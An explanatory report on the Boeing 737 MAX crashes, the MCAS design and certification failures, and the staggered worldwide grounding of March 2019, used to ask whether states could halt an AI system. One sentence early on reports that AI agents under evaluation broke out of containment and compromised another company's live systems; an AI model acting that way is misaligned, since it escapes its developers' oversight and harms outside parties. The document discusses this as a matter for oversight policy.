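# The worldwide grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, and whether it is a model for pausing an AI system

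## The two crashes and the rules for stopping an aircraft type

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle passenger jet, the fourth generation of a design that regulators first approved in 1967. It began carrying passengers in May 2017. Within two years, two had crashed, one in Indonesia and one in Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In March 2019, aviation authorities around the world grounded the type, meaning they ordered it to stop flying. China acted first and the European Union followed. The United States, whose Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, was among the last. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, and other authorities took longer.

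States that compete in trade and many other areas took a very valuable product out of use within days. One airline's 2011 order, most of it for the MAX, came to $22 billion, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Could these states do the same with an AI system?

That depends a good deal on what "stop" means. It can mean a halt of use, which stops people from using an existing product or model, or a halt of development, which stops the design, training or internal use of new ones. The grounding was a halt of use. The FAA addressed its order of 13 March 2019 to the operators of two MAX models, and such an order leaves the manufacturer free to keep designing and building. Grounding an airliner removes most of the danger because the aircraft can't crash while it is parked. An AI model, however,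 can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI report on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents still under evaluation broke out of containment and compromised another company's live systems. An order that only withdrew released models from the public would not have applied to those agents.

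### Why the MAX had MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing judged that it had no time to design a new aircraft. It decided to create the MAX by putting larger, more efficient engines on the existing 737. The 737 sits low because it was designed when passengers boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted bags into the hold by hand. The engines of the previous generation, the 737 NG, cleared the ground by 17 inches, compared with 29 for Boeing's 757. The new engines did not fit in the same position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up.

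This changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. On the MAX, adding thrust with the nose already high tended to push the nose higher still. In a steep test turn that the FAA requires, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled, where the rules demand a smooth force. Boeing's engineers first considered small metal vanes on the wings, which did not work well enough, and then settled on software: the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor reported too high an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. (Flight tests in 2020 with MCAS switched off suggested to the American, Canadian and European authorities that the aircraft might have met the standards without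 it.)

Boeing also wanted 737 NG pilots to move to the MAX without simulator training. The FAA grades the training for such a move, called "differences training", from level A, which can be as little as reading a bulletin, to level E, which requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. The MAX's chief project engineer told House committee staff that level B, which a pilot can complete on a computer, was "a design objective". Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training, and Southwest had 200 on firm order with options on 191 more. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved level B and expected the course to take about two hours.

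In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign of MCAS that gave it more power over the stabilizer at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to remove all mention of MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

### How it failed

A MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but the original MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down. The pilots could pull the nose back up and trim the stabilizer the other way. If the false reading continued, MCAS acted again, adding to any stabilizer movement they had not undone. In 2016 a Boeing engineer asked whether this repetition was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS might eventually end up in "a large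 mistrim".

The remedy was to flip two cutout switches, which cut electrical power to the stabilizer's motor. A crew first had to identify the fault amid several simultaneous alarms, and nobody had told them that MCAS existed. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would react within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*; the House committee puts the figure in the guidance at four. In Boeing's simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and found the outcome "catastrophic".

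The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished sensor to the left side of a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the 90-minute flight to Jakarta that followed, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, riding in the spare cockpit seat, recognised the problem and talked the crew through the cutout switches, and they landed safely. The captain logged the warnings he had seen but did not mention using the switches. On 29 October 2018 a different crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. Thirteen minutes after take-off the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

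Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019. This aircraft had no known technical problems. According to the Ethiopian investigators' interim report, on which the House committee relied, the take-off was normal, but the left sensor then began to misread and MCAS triggered four times. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

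Some people blamed the crews and the airlines. Their best evidence is the flight to Jakarta, which showed that pilots could survive the fault. But that crew had the help of a third pilot who wasn't flying the aircraft, and the two pilots of flight 610 had more than 5,100 and 4,200 hours on 737s. Indonesia's investigators blamed design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued Lion Air crash* reports that they called both the design of MCAS and its American certification "inadequate". They also found that Lion Air's maintenance crews had missed a miscalibrated sensor.

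### Boeing's employees as the FAA's inspectors

US law lets the FAA delegate certification tasks to qualified people at the manufacturer. Authorities in other countries do something similar, because manufacturers know their products best and regulators are short of staff. The current US arrangement dates from 2005. Boeing employees called "authorized representatives" check parts of a design against the rules on the FAA's behalf, while remaining on Boeing's payroll. The FAA was supposed to delegate the routine work and keep whatever was new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91.

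This gave Boeing a reason to play down how new MCAS was. In 2013 a group of employees met to discuss the name, and warned in their minutes that stressing a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, a function that earlier 737s already had. They checked the plan with an authorized representative, who agreed. The House committee found no evidence that the representative told the FAA.

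Some people in these posts raised the right concerns. One asked in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS, and in 2016, after a test flight, another raised concerns about faulty readings and repeated activation. Colleagues at Boeing discounted the concerns, and no specific rule required anyone to report them to the FAA. In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who answered said they had felt "undue pressure".

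The Transportation Department's inspector general, a watchdog separate from Congress, reached similar conclusions. The inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the changes that strengthened MCAS, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). In a second report, the inspector general blamed the FAA's own guidance and processes for a "significant misunderstanding" of the system, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The inspector general also judged the FAA's process inadequate for new systems on old designs, which The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* treats as a key finding.

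Barkett and colleagues see the same dynamic in AI, where developers write, apply and enforce their own safety policies. The likeness is limited because the FAA delegated a power that it held in law and could take back, while a developer's voluntary policy involves no such power.

### What the House committee found

The committee's Democratic staff published their findings in September 2020, after 18 months of work and some 600,000 pages of records. Their main complaint about the design is that neither Boeing nor the FAA classed MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have drawn closer scrutiny. Boeing did not redo its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign. The chief project engineer who approved that redesign told the staff he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. The finished system also broke Boeing's own requirement that it "not interfere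 with dive recovery".

The House committee makes three main charges of concealment against Boeing. First, Boeing kept the existence of MCAS from pilots. Second, it recorded the ten-second simulator result in at least six internal documents, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it, but the committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA or the airlines. Third, Boeing delivered about 200 aircraft after learning that a standard warning, which tells pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing found that fault in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and acknowledged it only after the Lion Air crash.

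Boeing rejects part of this. In a September 2020 letter, it told the committee that its staff had repeatedly named MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators, but objects to how Boeing presented it. A joint review by several countries' authorities supports the committee on this point. It found that information about MCAS had reached disconnected groups inside the FAA in fragments, so hardly anyone could understand what the system did.

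Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Two of them had already argued that the FAA followed the certification process in place at the time, and that the assumptions behind it now needed review (Air Freight News, *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing*, 2020). The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because the Democratic staff also note that Boeing and the FAA considered the aircraft compliant. The staff take two crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the system was broken. Their charge of concealment rests mostly on the Boeing documents they quote.

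### Who may stop an aircraft

An airliner needs two approvals before it can carry passengers: a type certificate for the design and a certificate of airworthiness for the individual aircraft, issued by the country that registers it. The country whose authority issues the type certificate is called the state of design and is responsible for the type's continued safety. For the MAX that is the United States, where the FAA amended the 737's existing certificate on 8 March 2017 to cover the new model. If a danger turns up later, an authority can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, change or stop flying the aircraft. The FAA issued one nine days after the Lion Air crash but let the fleet keep flying, even after estimating that December that an unrepaired MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime.

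The international rules come from the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which governments signed in Chicago in 1944. Article 1 recognises each state's complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. A national authority can therefore ground an aircraft type by forbidding the country's own airlines to fly it and by barring foreign airlines from flying it in the country's airspace. Neither step requires the consent of the state of design.

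Article 33, by contrast, obliges states to recognise a certificate of airworthiness from the country of registration, provided that the requirements behind it match or exceed the convention's minimum standards. Without this rule, an aircraft might need new papers at every border. The article applies only to individual aircraft, and states recognise type certificates through national law and agreements between authorities. A state that has lost faith in the standards behind a certificate of airworthiness can also use the proviso to argue that it no longer has to honour the certificate.

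Under Annex 13 to the convention, the state where a crash happened leads the investigation. The states of registry, operator, design and manufacture may each appoint an accredited representative, and so may any state that supplies information, facilities or experts at the investigators' request. A state whose citizens died may send an expert. Indonesia led the Lion Air inquiry, and Australia appointed an accredited representative, as ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* records. The United States had a right to take part in both inquiries but led neither, so it could not keep the evidence to itself.

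Despite these powers, other countries normally followed the FAA. The state of design has the test data, the engineers and daily access to the manufacturer, and a second full certification would repeat years of work. Europe had its own reason to keep this arrangement, because Airbus needs American acceptance of its jets. The American safety record also inspired trust, since US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved the MAX 19 days after the FAA did, and very few countries, Brazil among them, required specific training for it. Foreign authorities also got much of their information about the aircraft from Boeing. At the 2013 meeting about the name, the employees also agreed to keep their technical presentation to EASA consistent with the description of MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim.

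## China, Europe and some fifty authorities ground the aircraft first

Flight 302 crashed at 05:44 UTC on Sunday 10 March 2019, early afternoon in Beijing. By nine the next morning China's regulator had ordered the country's airlines to stop flying the MAX 8, the version in both crashes. Over the next two and a half days dozens of other authorities issued similar orders, while the FAA stood by the aircraft. At first none of them knew why flight 302 had crashed. The French investigators did not plan to start analysing its flight recorders until 15 March, according to FlightGlobal.

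### China orders a stop

The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) issued its notice at 9:00 on Monday 11 March and gave airlines until 18:00 to suspend commercial flights, according to a translation in FTN News (2019). But no Chinese airline had a MAX in the air at 8:00, according to The Air Current's *China’s aviation regulator orders grounding of 737 Max*, so the CAAC had presumably warned them in private. The airlines had scheduled 355 domestic MAX flights that day (Sito and Lee, 2019, *Aviation regulators of China, elsewhere ordered Boeing’s 737 MAX 8 to stop*).

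China had the largest MAX fleet in the world, about a quarter of the total. A Chinese government agency put it at 96 aircraft in a social media notice that it later deleted, and Goh, writing for Reuters, counted 97 of the 371 worldwide.

The CAAC's stated grounds were thin and relied on facts already in the news. It said the crashes showed "some degree of similarity", because both involved newly delivered aircraft and happened during take-off, and it cited its principle of "zero tolerance" for safety hazards. Li Jian, the CAAC's deputy head, told the press that the design of the latest 737 had "changed somewhat", which could bring "risks and uncertainty". He also said regulators were not sure pilots had "the courage or capability" to fly it.

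However, the CAAC had been asking questions for months. After the Lion Air crash it inspected the airlines that flew the MAX, met them to discuss possible "hidden safety dangers" in the aircraft, and asked them to revise their manuals and train their pilots further. It also questioned Boeing and US officials. Chinese officials and pilots complained that the answers were evasive, according to a Washington Post report that the South China Morning Post carried as *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge*. The CAAC therefore would not let flights resume until it had contacted the FAA and Boeing and confirmed that there were measures to make the aircraft safe.

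According to *China’s 737 move shows growing global aviation clout* (2019), an AFP analysis in the Oman Observer, the CAAC had until then normally followed the FAA's lead, and China's safety record had improved after a series of crashes in the 1990s partly because it invited the FAA to work with its regulator.

Indonesia grounded its eleven MAX 8s about nine hours after China acted. Lion Air had ten of them and Garuda, the national airline, had one. Several airlines stopped flying the aircraft without being ordered to, among them Ethiopian Airlines, Cayman Airways and Comair of South Africa. Comair stressed that neither its regulator nor Boeing had asked it to stop, according to a statement in the trade publication ATW's running log of the groundings.

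### Singapore, Britain and then EASA

China and Indonesia had stopped only their own airlines from flying the MAX, so a foreign MAX could still land in Jakarta. Singapore went further and barred all versions of the MAX from flying in or out, whoever operated them, from 14:00 local time on Tuesday 12 March. Australia did the same within hours. No Australian airline flew the MAX, but the ban affected two foreign airlines, Fiji Airways and Singapore's SilkAir. Malaysia, which also had no MAX operators, followed that evening.

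European regulators said on Monday that it was too soon to act, according to Fortune's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019). But on Tuesday Britain's Civil Aviation Authority stopped commercial passenger flights of the 737 MAX into, out of and over the country. In a statement quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group, it said this was a precaution because it did not have enough information from the flight recorder. The FAA was citing the same lack of information as its reason to let the aircraft fly.

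*Europe Preparing to Ground Boeing 737 Max After U.K. Halts Flights* (Katz, Jasper and García Pérez, 2019) reported by 14:18 UTC that the rest of Europe would follow the U.K. Ireland's ban took effect at 15:00. Germany's transport minister announced his country's ban in a television interview. France closed its airspace to the aircraft and pointed out that no French airline flew it.

EASA's two orders took effect at 19:00 UTC. An airworthiness directive suspended all MAX 8 and MAX 9 flights by European operators, except for one ferry flight without passengers to a place where the aircraft could await repair. A safety directive required every foreign airline holding an EASA authorisation to stop commercial MAX flights into, within or out of the European Union. After the Lion Air crash, EASA had endorsed the FAA's directive on the day the FAA issued it. This time there was no FAA directive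 to endorse, and EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2019-0051R1* (2019), a revision from later that month, lists the corresponding foreign directive as "None".

EASA explained its reasoning in *Safety Directive 2019-01* (2019). The FAA had ordered changes to the flight manual after the first crash, but another MAX had crashed anyway. EASA wrote that it "cannot be excluded that similar causes may have contributed to both events", which meant the FAA's changes might not have worked. EASA also noted that two fatal accidents in under six months were unusual for a young aircraft type, and that it lacked direct access to the investigation.

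Patrick Ky, EASA's executive director, complained about that last point to members of the European Parliament on 18 March. He said EASA was "not allowed to participate" and had had to rely on public information and whatever the FAA passed on, as Morgan reports in *Boeing Crash Could Be ‘Scandal To Rival Dieselgate’, Say MEPs*. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) gives a more favourable account, in which Ethiopia formally asked the agency to take part and one of its officers attended the reading of the recorders in Paris. The two accounts conflict, but the disagreement doesn't affect EASA's orders of 12 March, which it issued before the work in Paris began.

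EASA's later accounts of how much it knew also differ from what it said at the time. In the 2021 report, EASA attributes the orders to "technical evidence" that the two crashes had similar causes, and Ky told the parliamentarians that EASA had analysed data more deeply than, he suspected, anyone else had at the time. Yet on the day of the grounding, EASA announced that it was too early to draw conclusions about the cause. That announcement is the better guide, because if EASA had strong technical evidence that evening, it left that evidence out of a directive meant to justify stopping the aircraft.

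Ky was also defending his agency against the charge that it had been slower than its own members. He answered that the national authorities had only closed their airspace, while EASA had grounded the aircraft. The difference is real in law, since an airspace ban doesn't bind an aircraft flying somewhere else, but it mattered little to passengers in London or Dublin that afternoon.

### Canada and the satellite data

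A grounding would disrupt Canada more than most countries. Air Canada had 24 MAX 8s, WestJet 13 and Sunwing 4, and Air Canada's alone carried 9,000 to 12,000 passengers a day, according to Travelweek's *Boeing and the worldwide grounding of the 737 Max*. Canada also had some reason for confidence. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had referred pilots to an existing five-step procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Pilots had to memorise two of the steps and could look up the rest. Transport Canada made Canadian crews memorise all five, because a pilot dealing with MCAS has little time to read.

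Early in the week Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, said he would board a MAX 8 "without hesitation". On Tuesday he told lawmakers it was still too early to know the cause. At about 11:45 a.m. Ottawa time on Wednesday (15:45 UTC), he closed Canadian airspace to the MAX 8 and MAX 9.

In between, his officials had received data from Aireon, a company that tracks aircraft by satellite. Its satellites pick up the GPS positions that airliners broadcast and relay them to the ground. Canadian experts used the data to reconstruct the path and height of flight 302 and compare them with those of the Lion Air flight. Both aircraft had risen and dipped repeatedly after take-off. At the press conference, Garneau used his hand to show why the Lion Air aircraft had moved this way, with MCAS pushing the nose down and the pilot pulling it back up.

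A position track shows how an aircraft moved, but not what a sensor was reading or what moved the stabilizer, so a similar path was only a clue to a similar cause. Garneau called the data "not conclusive" but said it passed "a certain threshold in our minds", as National Observer reported. He was more cautious in his written statement of the same day, Transport Canada's *Minister Garneau statement regarding restricting airspace to Boeing 737 MAX 8* (2019), where he said it was too soon to make direct links between the crashes. The United States followed about two hours after Canada.

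A year later, members of parliament asked Garneau why he had waited while other countries acted as a precaution. He replied that on 10 March the cause could have been a mechanical fault, a pilot's mistake or terrorism, and that Canada decides on "scientific information" (Standing Committee on Transport, Infrastructure and Communities, *Evidence*, 2020). He added that, to his knowledge, Canada was the only country that ever explained its decision. In fact, the Chinese, British and European authorities had all published reasons, though unlike his, theirs contained no data from flight 302.

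### How many authorities acted

The number of authorities that grounded the MAX before the FAA did is usually given as 51. That is about right, but the exact count depends on how one treats Europe. Lists of the groundings include fifteen EU members, including Britain, which was still in the EU, both individually and under EASA.

| Date (March 2019) | EU members and EASA listed separately | EASA counted once for all its members |
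|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 25 | 13 |
| 13 (including the FAA) | 37 | 34 |
| 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 15 to 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 84 | 69 |

Leaving out the FAA, at most 63 authorities had acted by the end of 13 March on the first method and at most 48 on the second. The true numbers may be lower because some of that day's orders may have come after the American one. The figure of 51 lies between the two, so it probably includes at least some EU members separately. Counting countries instead of authorities would give an even higher number, since EASA's orders covered all 28 EU members and four neighbours. Some cases are also hard to classify. Ethiopian Airlines, for example, parked its fleet at once, but Ethiopia's authority did not issue a formal order until 14 March.

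A count of authorities also gives Macau the same weight as China. After EASA's orders, the big fleets still flying were North American. Three US airlines together had 72 aircraft, and Air Canada and WestJet had 37 between them.

By 18 March airlines had parked every MAX in the world, 387 aircraft that had been making about 8,600 flights a week. Fortune (2019) gives 387 as the number Boeing had delivered, so the figure may include the two that crashed.

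### Why the halt spread

New evidence about flight 302 explains the last groundings much better than the first. Canada had the satellite tracks, and the FAA cited refined tracking data and wreckage when it eventually grounded the aircraft. China had none of this evidence, and Britain said it banned the aircraft because it lacked data. According to Palazzo and Whitley (2019), in *Boeing 737 Max Is Grounded Across the World*, the FAA said on Tuesday that no other authority had given it data that would justify action.

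Still, the second crash was itself evidence. A bad repair or a confused crew might explain one crash of a new aircraft, but two in less than five months, both within minutes of take-off, pointed towards the aircraft. The second also came after the FAA had told airlines how to handle the fault suspected in the first. Even without data from the flight recorders, an authority could reasonably think that a problem with the aircraft had become more likely.

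Whether a regulator should act before investigators know the cause depends on which mistake is worse. The FAA's practice was to keep an aircraft flying until investigators found a reason to ground it, while Australia, Britain and EASA grounded the MAX until someone could show it was safe. Skift (2019) described this as a break with the FAA's data-driven approach to accidents, and Robert Mann, an American aviation consultant, told AFP that hard data was "becoming subordinate to public opinion". The criticism has some merit, because the published reasoning was poor. But an unnecessary ban would have meant a few weeks of cancelled flights, whereas waiting for the flight recorder data meant carrying passengers on an aircraft that might have a fatal flaw.

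Many authorities had almost nothing to lose by banning the MAX. Australia, France, Malaysia, New Zealand and Macau had no airlines of their own flying it, while the United States and Canada, which had large fleets, acted late. China was an exception, since it had the most aircraft to ground and acted first.

Some authorities acted partly because others had. In *AACM suspends flight applications of B737 MAX aircraft* (2019), the Civil Aviation Authority of Macao attributed its suspension to the two accidents and to the precautions that authorities elsewhere were taking. No MAX was flying to Macau at the time. The airline Norwegian, which had 18 of the aircraft, said it was parking them because "multiple aviation authorities" had suspended the MAX. Thailand's regulator gave a different kind of reason on 13 March. It said that the cause was unclear and that neither the manufacturer nor the state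 of design had shown evident measures to manage the risk (Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand, *CAAT temporarily suspends the operations of 737 Max 9*, 2019).

It is hard to say how much of the spread was imitation. The daily count rose steeply, which could have happened because authorities copied one another, or because they all looked at the same two crashes and took different lengths of time to decide. Separating the two explanations would take a statistical study of the timing, which the press accounts and official statements don't contain.

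The bans also spread through the route network. An airliner is useful only between places that both accept it, so each ban left airlines with less to lose from the next. Fiji Airways flew its two MAX 8s to Australia and New Zealand and lost much of their use when those countries banned them. Fiji then grounded them too. Thai Lion Air could no longer fly its MAX 9s south once Malaysia and Singapore had banned the type, and Thailand, which had said on Monday that it had no plans to ground it, suspended it on Wednesday. Sunwing parked its four aircraft before Canada acted, citing "evolving commercial reasons unrelated to safety", including bans at its holiday destinations. Bans on AI services lack this effect, because blocking a service in one country does little to stop people in neighbouring countries from using it.

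In *Boeing 737 MAX Groundings Break Protocol And New Ground*, Broderick and Dubois disagree with the many people in the industry who first read China's order as a move in its trade war with the United States. The suspicion was reasonable. The two governments were negotiating a trade deal, which US officials hoped to finish within weeks, and were reportedly discussing purchases of Boeing aircraft as part of it. China's state-owned manufacturer, COMAC, was developing a rival to the 737, the C919, and was struggling to get the FAA approval it needed to sell the plane to Western airlines. On 25 March China ordered 300 jets from Airbus's A320neo family, the MAX's direct competitor, according to AirlinesTravel.ro's *Boeing 737 MAX 8 Airworthiness Certification Suspended in China* (2019).

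Most of this looks weaker on inspection. China had put no tariffs on Boeing aircraft, even at the height of the dispute, and the grounding idled a quarter of the world's MAX fleet at Chinese airlines' expense. Li Jian denied any link to trade, but he would have done so in any case. COMAC was also Boeing's partner in a Chinese plant that finished 737s for delivery and had handed over its first MAX only three months earlier. Antagonizing the FAA was unlikely to help win approval for the C919. An order for 300 aircraft takes longer than two weeks to put together, although China may have chosen when to announce it.

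A desire for standing as a safety regulator is a more believable motive. "The Chinese want their regulatory agency to be considered a similar gold standard," said Chad Ohlandt, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Western industry sources told Goh that China had been trying for years to assert its independence as a safety regulator, and state media boasted that it had been first. This motive is compatible with concern about safety. The CAAC faced an unexplained second crash, had received unsatisfying answers for months, and had less reason than before to wait for Washington.

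The timing suggests that Europe did not ground the MAX as a favour to Airbus. European regulators held back on Monday, and EASA acted after several of its own members had. India and Vietnam also banned the aircraft, even though Indian airlines had firm orders for more than 260 MAX jets and Vietnam's VietJet had 200 on order.

Suspicion of China affected how others received the first order. FlightGlobal said that while only China and a few small carriers had stopped flying the aircraft, one could "put it down to politics, maybe". That explanation no longer worked once Australia and Britain, close American allies, had joined. Palazzo and Whitley write that the later bans helped to legitimise China's early verdict. A halt started by a rival of the product's home country seems to need support from states that are not rivals.

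### Whether anyone coordinated it

The grounding was coordinated within Europe, where EASA applied one set of rules to 32 countries at the same hour, but hardly at all elsewhere. Authorities did talk to each other. New Zealand consulted several, including the FAA, and Canada told the FAA what it was about to do. But each decided for itself under its own law. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that oversees the Chicago Convention, sets standards but has no power to ground an aircraft.

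The Flight Safety Foundation (2019) criticized the groundings as a "globally haphazard approach" and called for "harmonized decisions based on facts and evidence". In AIN's *Torqued* (2019), a former member of the US accident investigation board objected that China and others had acted with little or no US coordination and had published little analysis.

The authorities did not coordinate their bans, which caused practical trouble. China's order covered only the MAX 8, Singapore's covered every version, and Indonesia's did not apply to foreign aircraft. Two Turkish Airlines flights to Britain had to turn back in the air when Britain's ban came in. India avoided this by giving aircraft until 16:00 on Wednesday to get home. As late as June, Germany refused to let an empty Norwegian MAX cross its airspace on the way from Spain to Sweden, and the crew had to land in France.

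But coordinating in the usual way would not have grounded the aircraft sooner. Authorities had usually grounded aircraft together, following the regulator in the manufacturer's country, as CAPA's *Aviation safety regulators may diverge over Boeing 737 MAX's return* describes. This time that regulator, the FAA, opposed a grounding until Wednesday afternoon. By then airlines outside the United States had already parked most of their 315 aircraft.

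## The United States: why the FAA waited

The FAA grounded the MAX later than China and Europe did, even though it knew more about the aircraft's fault. By the end of 2018 it had described the fault in a binding directive, decided that MCAS needed a redesign, and estimated how many deaths the original version might cause. It still let the aircraft keep flying after the Lion Air crash and did not ground it until three days after the Ethiopian one.

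### The directive of November 2018

The FAA issued its emergency airworthiness directive on 7 November 2018, a day after Boeing sent airlines a similar bulletin. The directive warned that a single falsely high angle-of-attack reading could push the nose down repeatedly, with "possible impact with terrain". The remedy was a change to the flight manual. Pilots had to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer if the stabilizer moved without a command and they also saw any of nine listed signs, such as a shaking control column or disagreeing airspeed displays.

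The directive did not mention MCAS. FAA staff had named it in a draft but then removed the name. Stephen Dickson, who became the FAA's administrator later in 2019, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that a name missing from their manuals might have confused pilots in an emergency. The name was missing only because the FAA had let Boeing leave it out, so this is a poor excuse. Boeing told airlines about MCAS three days after the directive, when many of them had asked for more information.

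Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive was "clearly insufficient". It listed many signs, but they did not single out an MCAS failure. Pilots were supposed to use the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, but an MCAS failure looked quite different from one. The FAA also required no training on MCAS.

The FAA meant the directive to cover the period until Boeing had new software. On 27 November a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the software would take "maybe six weeks-ish". The FAA expected it by July 2019.

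### The estimate of fifteen crashes

On 3 December FAA staff used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to estimate what would happen if Boeing never fixed MCAS. In outline, an analyst estimates how often a fault will occur across a fleet, multiplies that by the chance that it causes an accident, and works out how many people would die.

The FAA assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft and that one crew in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS misfired. It also assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. From this it estimated 15.4 fatal accidents and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet. The House committee gives that life as 30 years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45. According to the committee, the FAA expected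 these crashes even with the November directive in effect.

Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said he knew of no other certified airliner with such an analysis. He said similar analyses for other aircraft had predicted ten fatal accidents or fewer, and asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX immediately.

The FAA waited partly because nearly all of the predicted crashes lay years ahead, in a fleet more than ten times as large as the one then flying. Suppose the risk was the same for every aircraft in every year, the fleet lasted 30 years, and an average of 400 aircraft flew until the fix arrived in July. The chance of another crash before the fix would be about 3 percent, which works out to an average of about five deaths. That is a lot of risk to accept from a known fault, but regulators often let aircraft fly while a manufacturer prepares a repair. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog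 Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* describes a safety device in the engines of the MAX and some Airbus jets that can let harmful air into the cockpit or cabin. Airlines are still flying those aircraft, and the software fix may not reach all of them until mid-2028.

FAA officials also thought the true risk was lower than the estimate. The Washington Examiner reports in *‘Clear from the beginning’* that one official told it such analyses often overstate the danger. According to Aerospace America, Dickson said the agency had believed the directive was enough. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that pilots "are part of the system" and that the FAA relied on them to step in. When he briefed DeFazio in February 2019, the FAA was calling the Lion Air crash a "one-off".

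The weak point in this analysis was the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail. The predicted number of crashes is proportional to that failure rate, so if one crew in ten failed, the same method would give 154 crashes over the fleet's life and, on the rough calculation above, about a one in four chance of a crash before July.

There was little evidence for the lower figure. In December 2018 the FAA knew of two flights on which MCAS had misfired. One had crashed, and on the other a third pilot had rescued the crew. Neither crew had the directive, so later crews could be expected to do better, but 99 percent was a lot to expect of a change to the manual. Even Boeing's test pilot had reacted too slowly in the simulator, though the FAA apparently didn't know that. According to HSToday, the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA also lacked measurements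 of how pilots react to abnormal situations.

Congress later ordered a National Academies of Sciences review of the method. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that the review panel made 13 recommendations in 2022 and that the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 estimate with the panel. Flying's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems* lists insufficient training and expertise among the weaknesses.

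It isn't clear that the FAA's leaders ever weighed the estimate. A review board in the Seattle office considered it on 11 December. Bahrami said a year later that he was not familiar with its details, and the FAA refused to tell the House committee which senior officials had known of it. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes, so the number of people at risk was growing.

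### Three days in March

On Monday 11 March, the day after flight 302 crashed, the FAA sent foreign authorities a notice that the MAX could keep flying. The agency acknowledged reports of similarities with the Lion Air crash but said it had no data from which "to draw any conclusions or take any actions".

On Tuesday Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, called President Donald Trump. Boeing said he repeated "our position that the MAX aircraft is safe". At 6:10 that evening Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting administrator, said that the agency's review had found no systemic performance problems and "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The call may have encouraged the FAA to keep letting the MAX fly, but it cannot have caused that policy, which the agency had announced the day before.

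Bahrami described to the House committee's staff what changed on Wednesday morning. Boeing's vice president for safety, Beth Pasztor, asked him to join an urgent call with Boeing's accident investigator in Ethiopia. Boeing sent over the flight paths of the two aircraft, overlaid, and explained how similar they were. It also reported that investigators had found a flap actuator in the wreckage, in the retracted position. Flaps are wing panels that pilots extend for take-off and then retract. MCAS works only when they are retracted, so it could have been active. After the call, Bahrami walked to Elwell's office and told him, "we need to ground the fleet."

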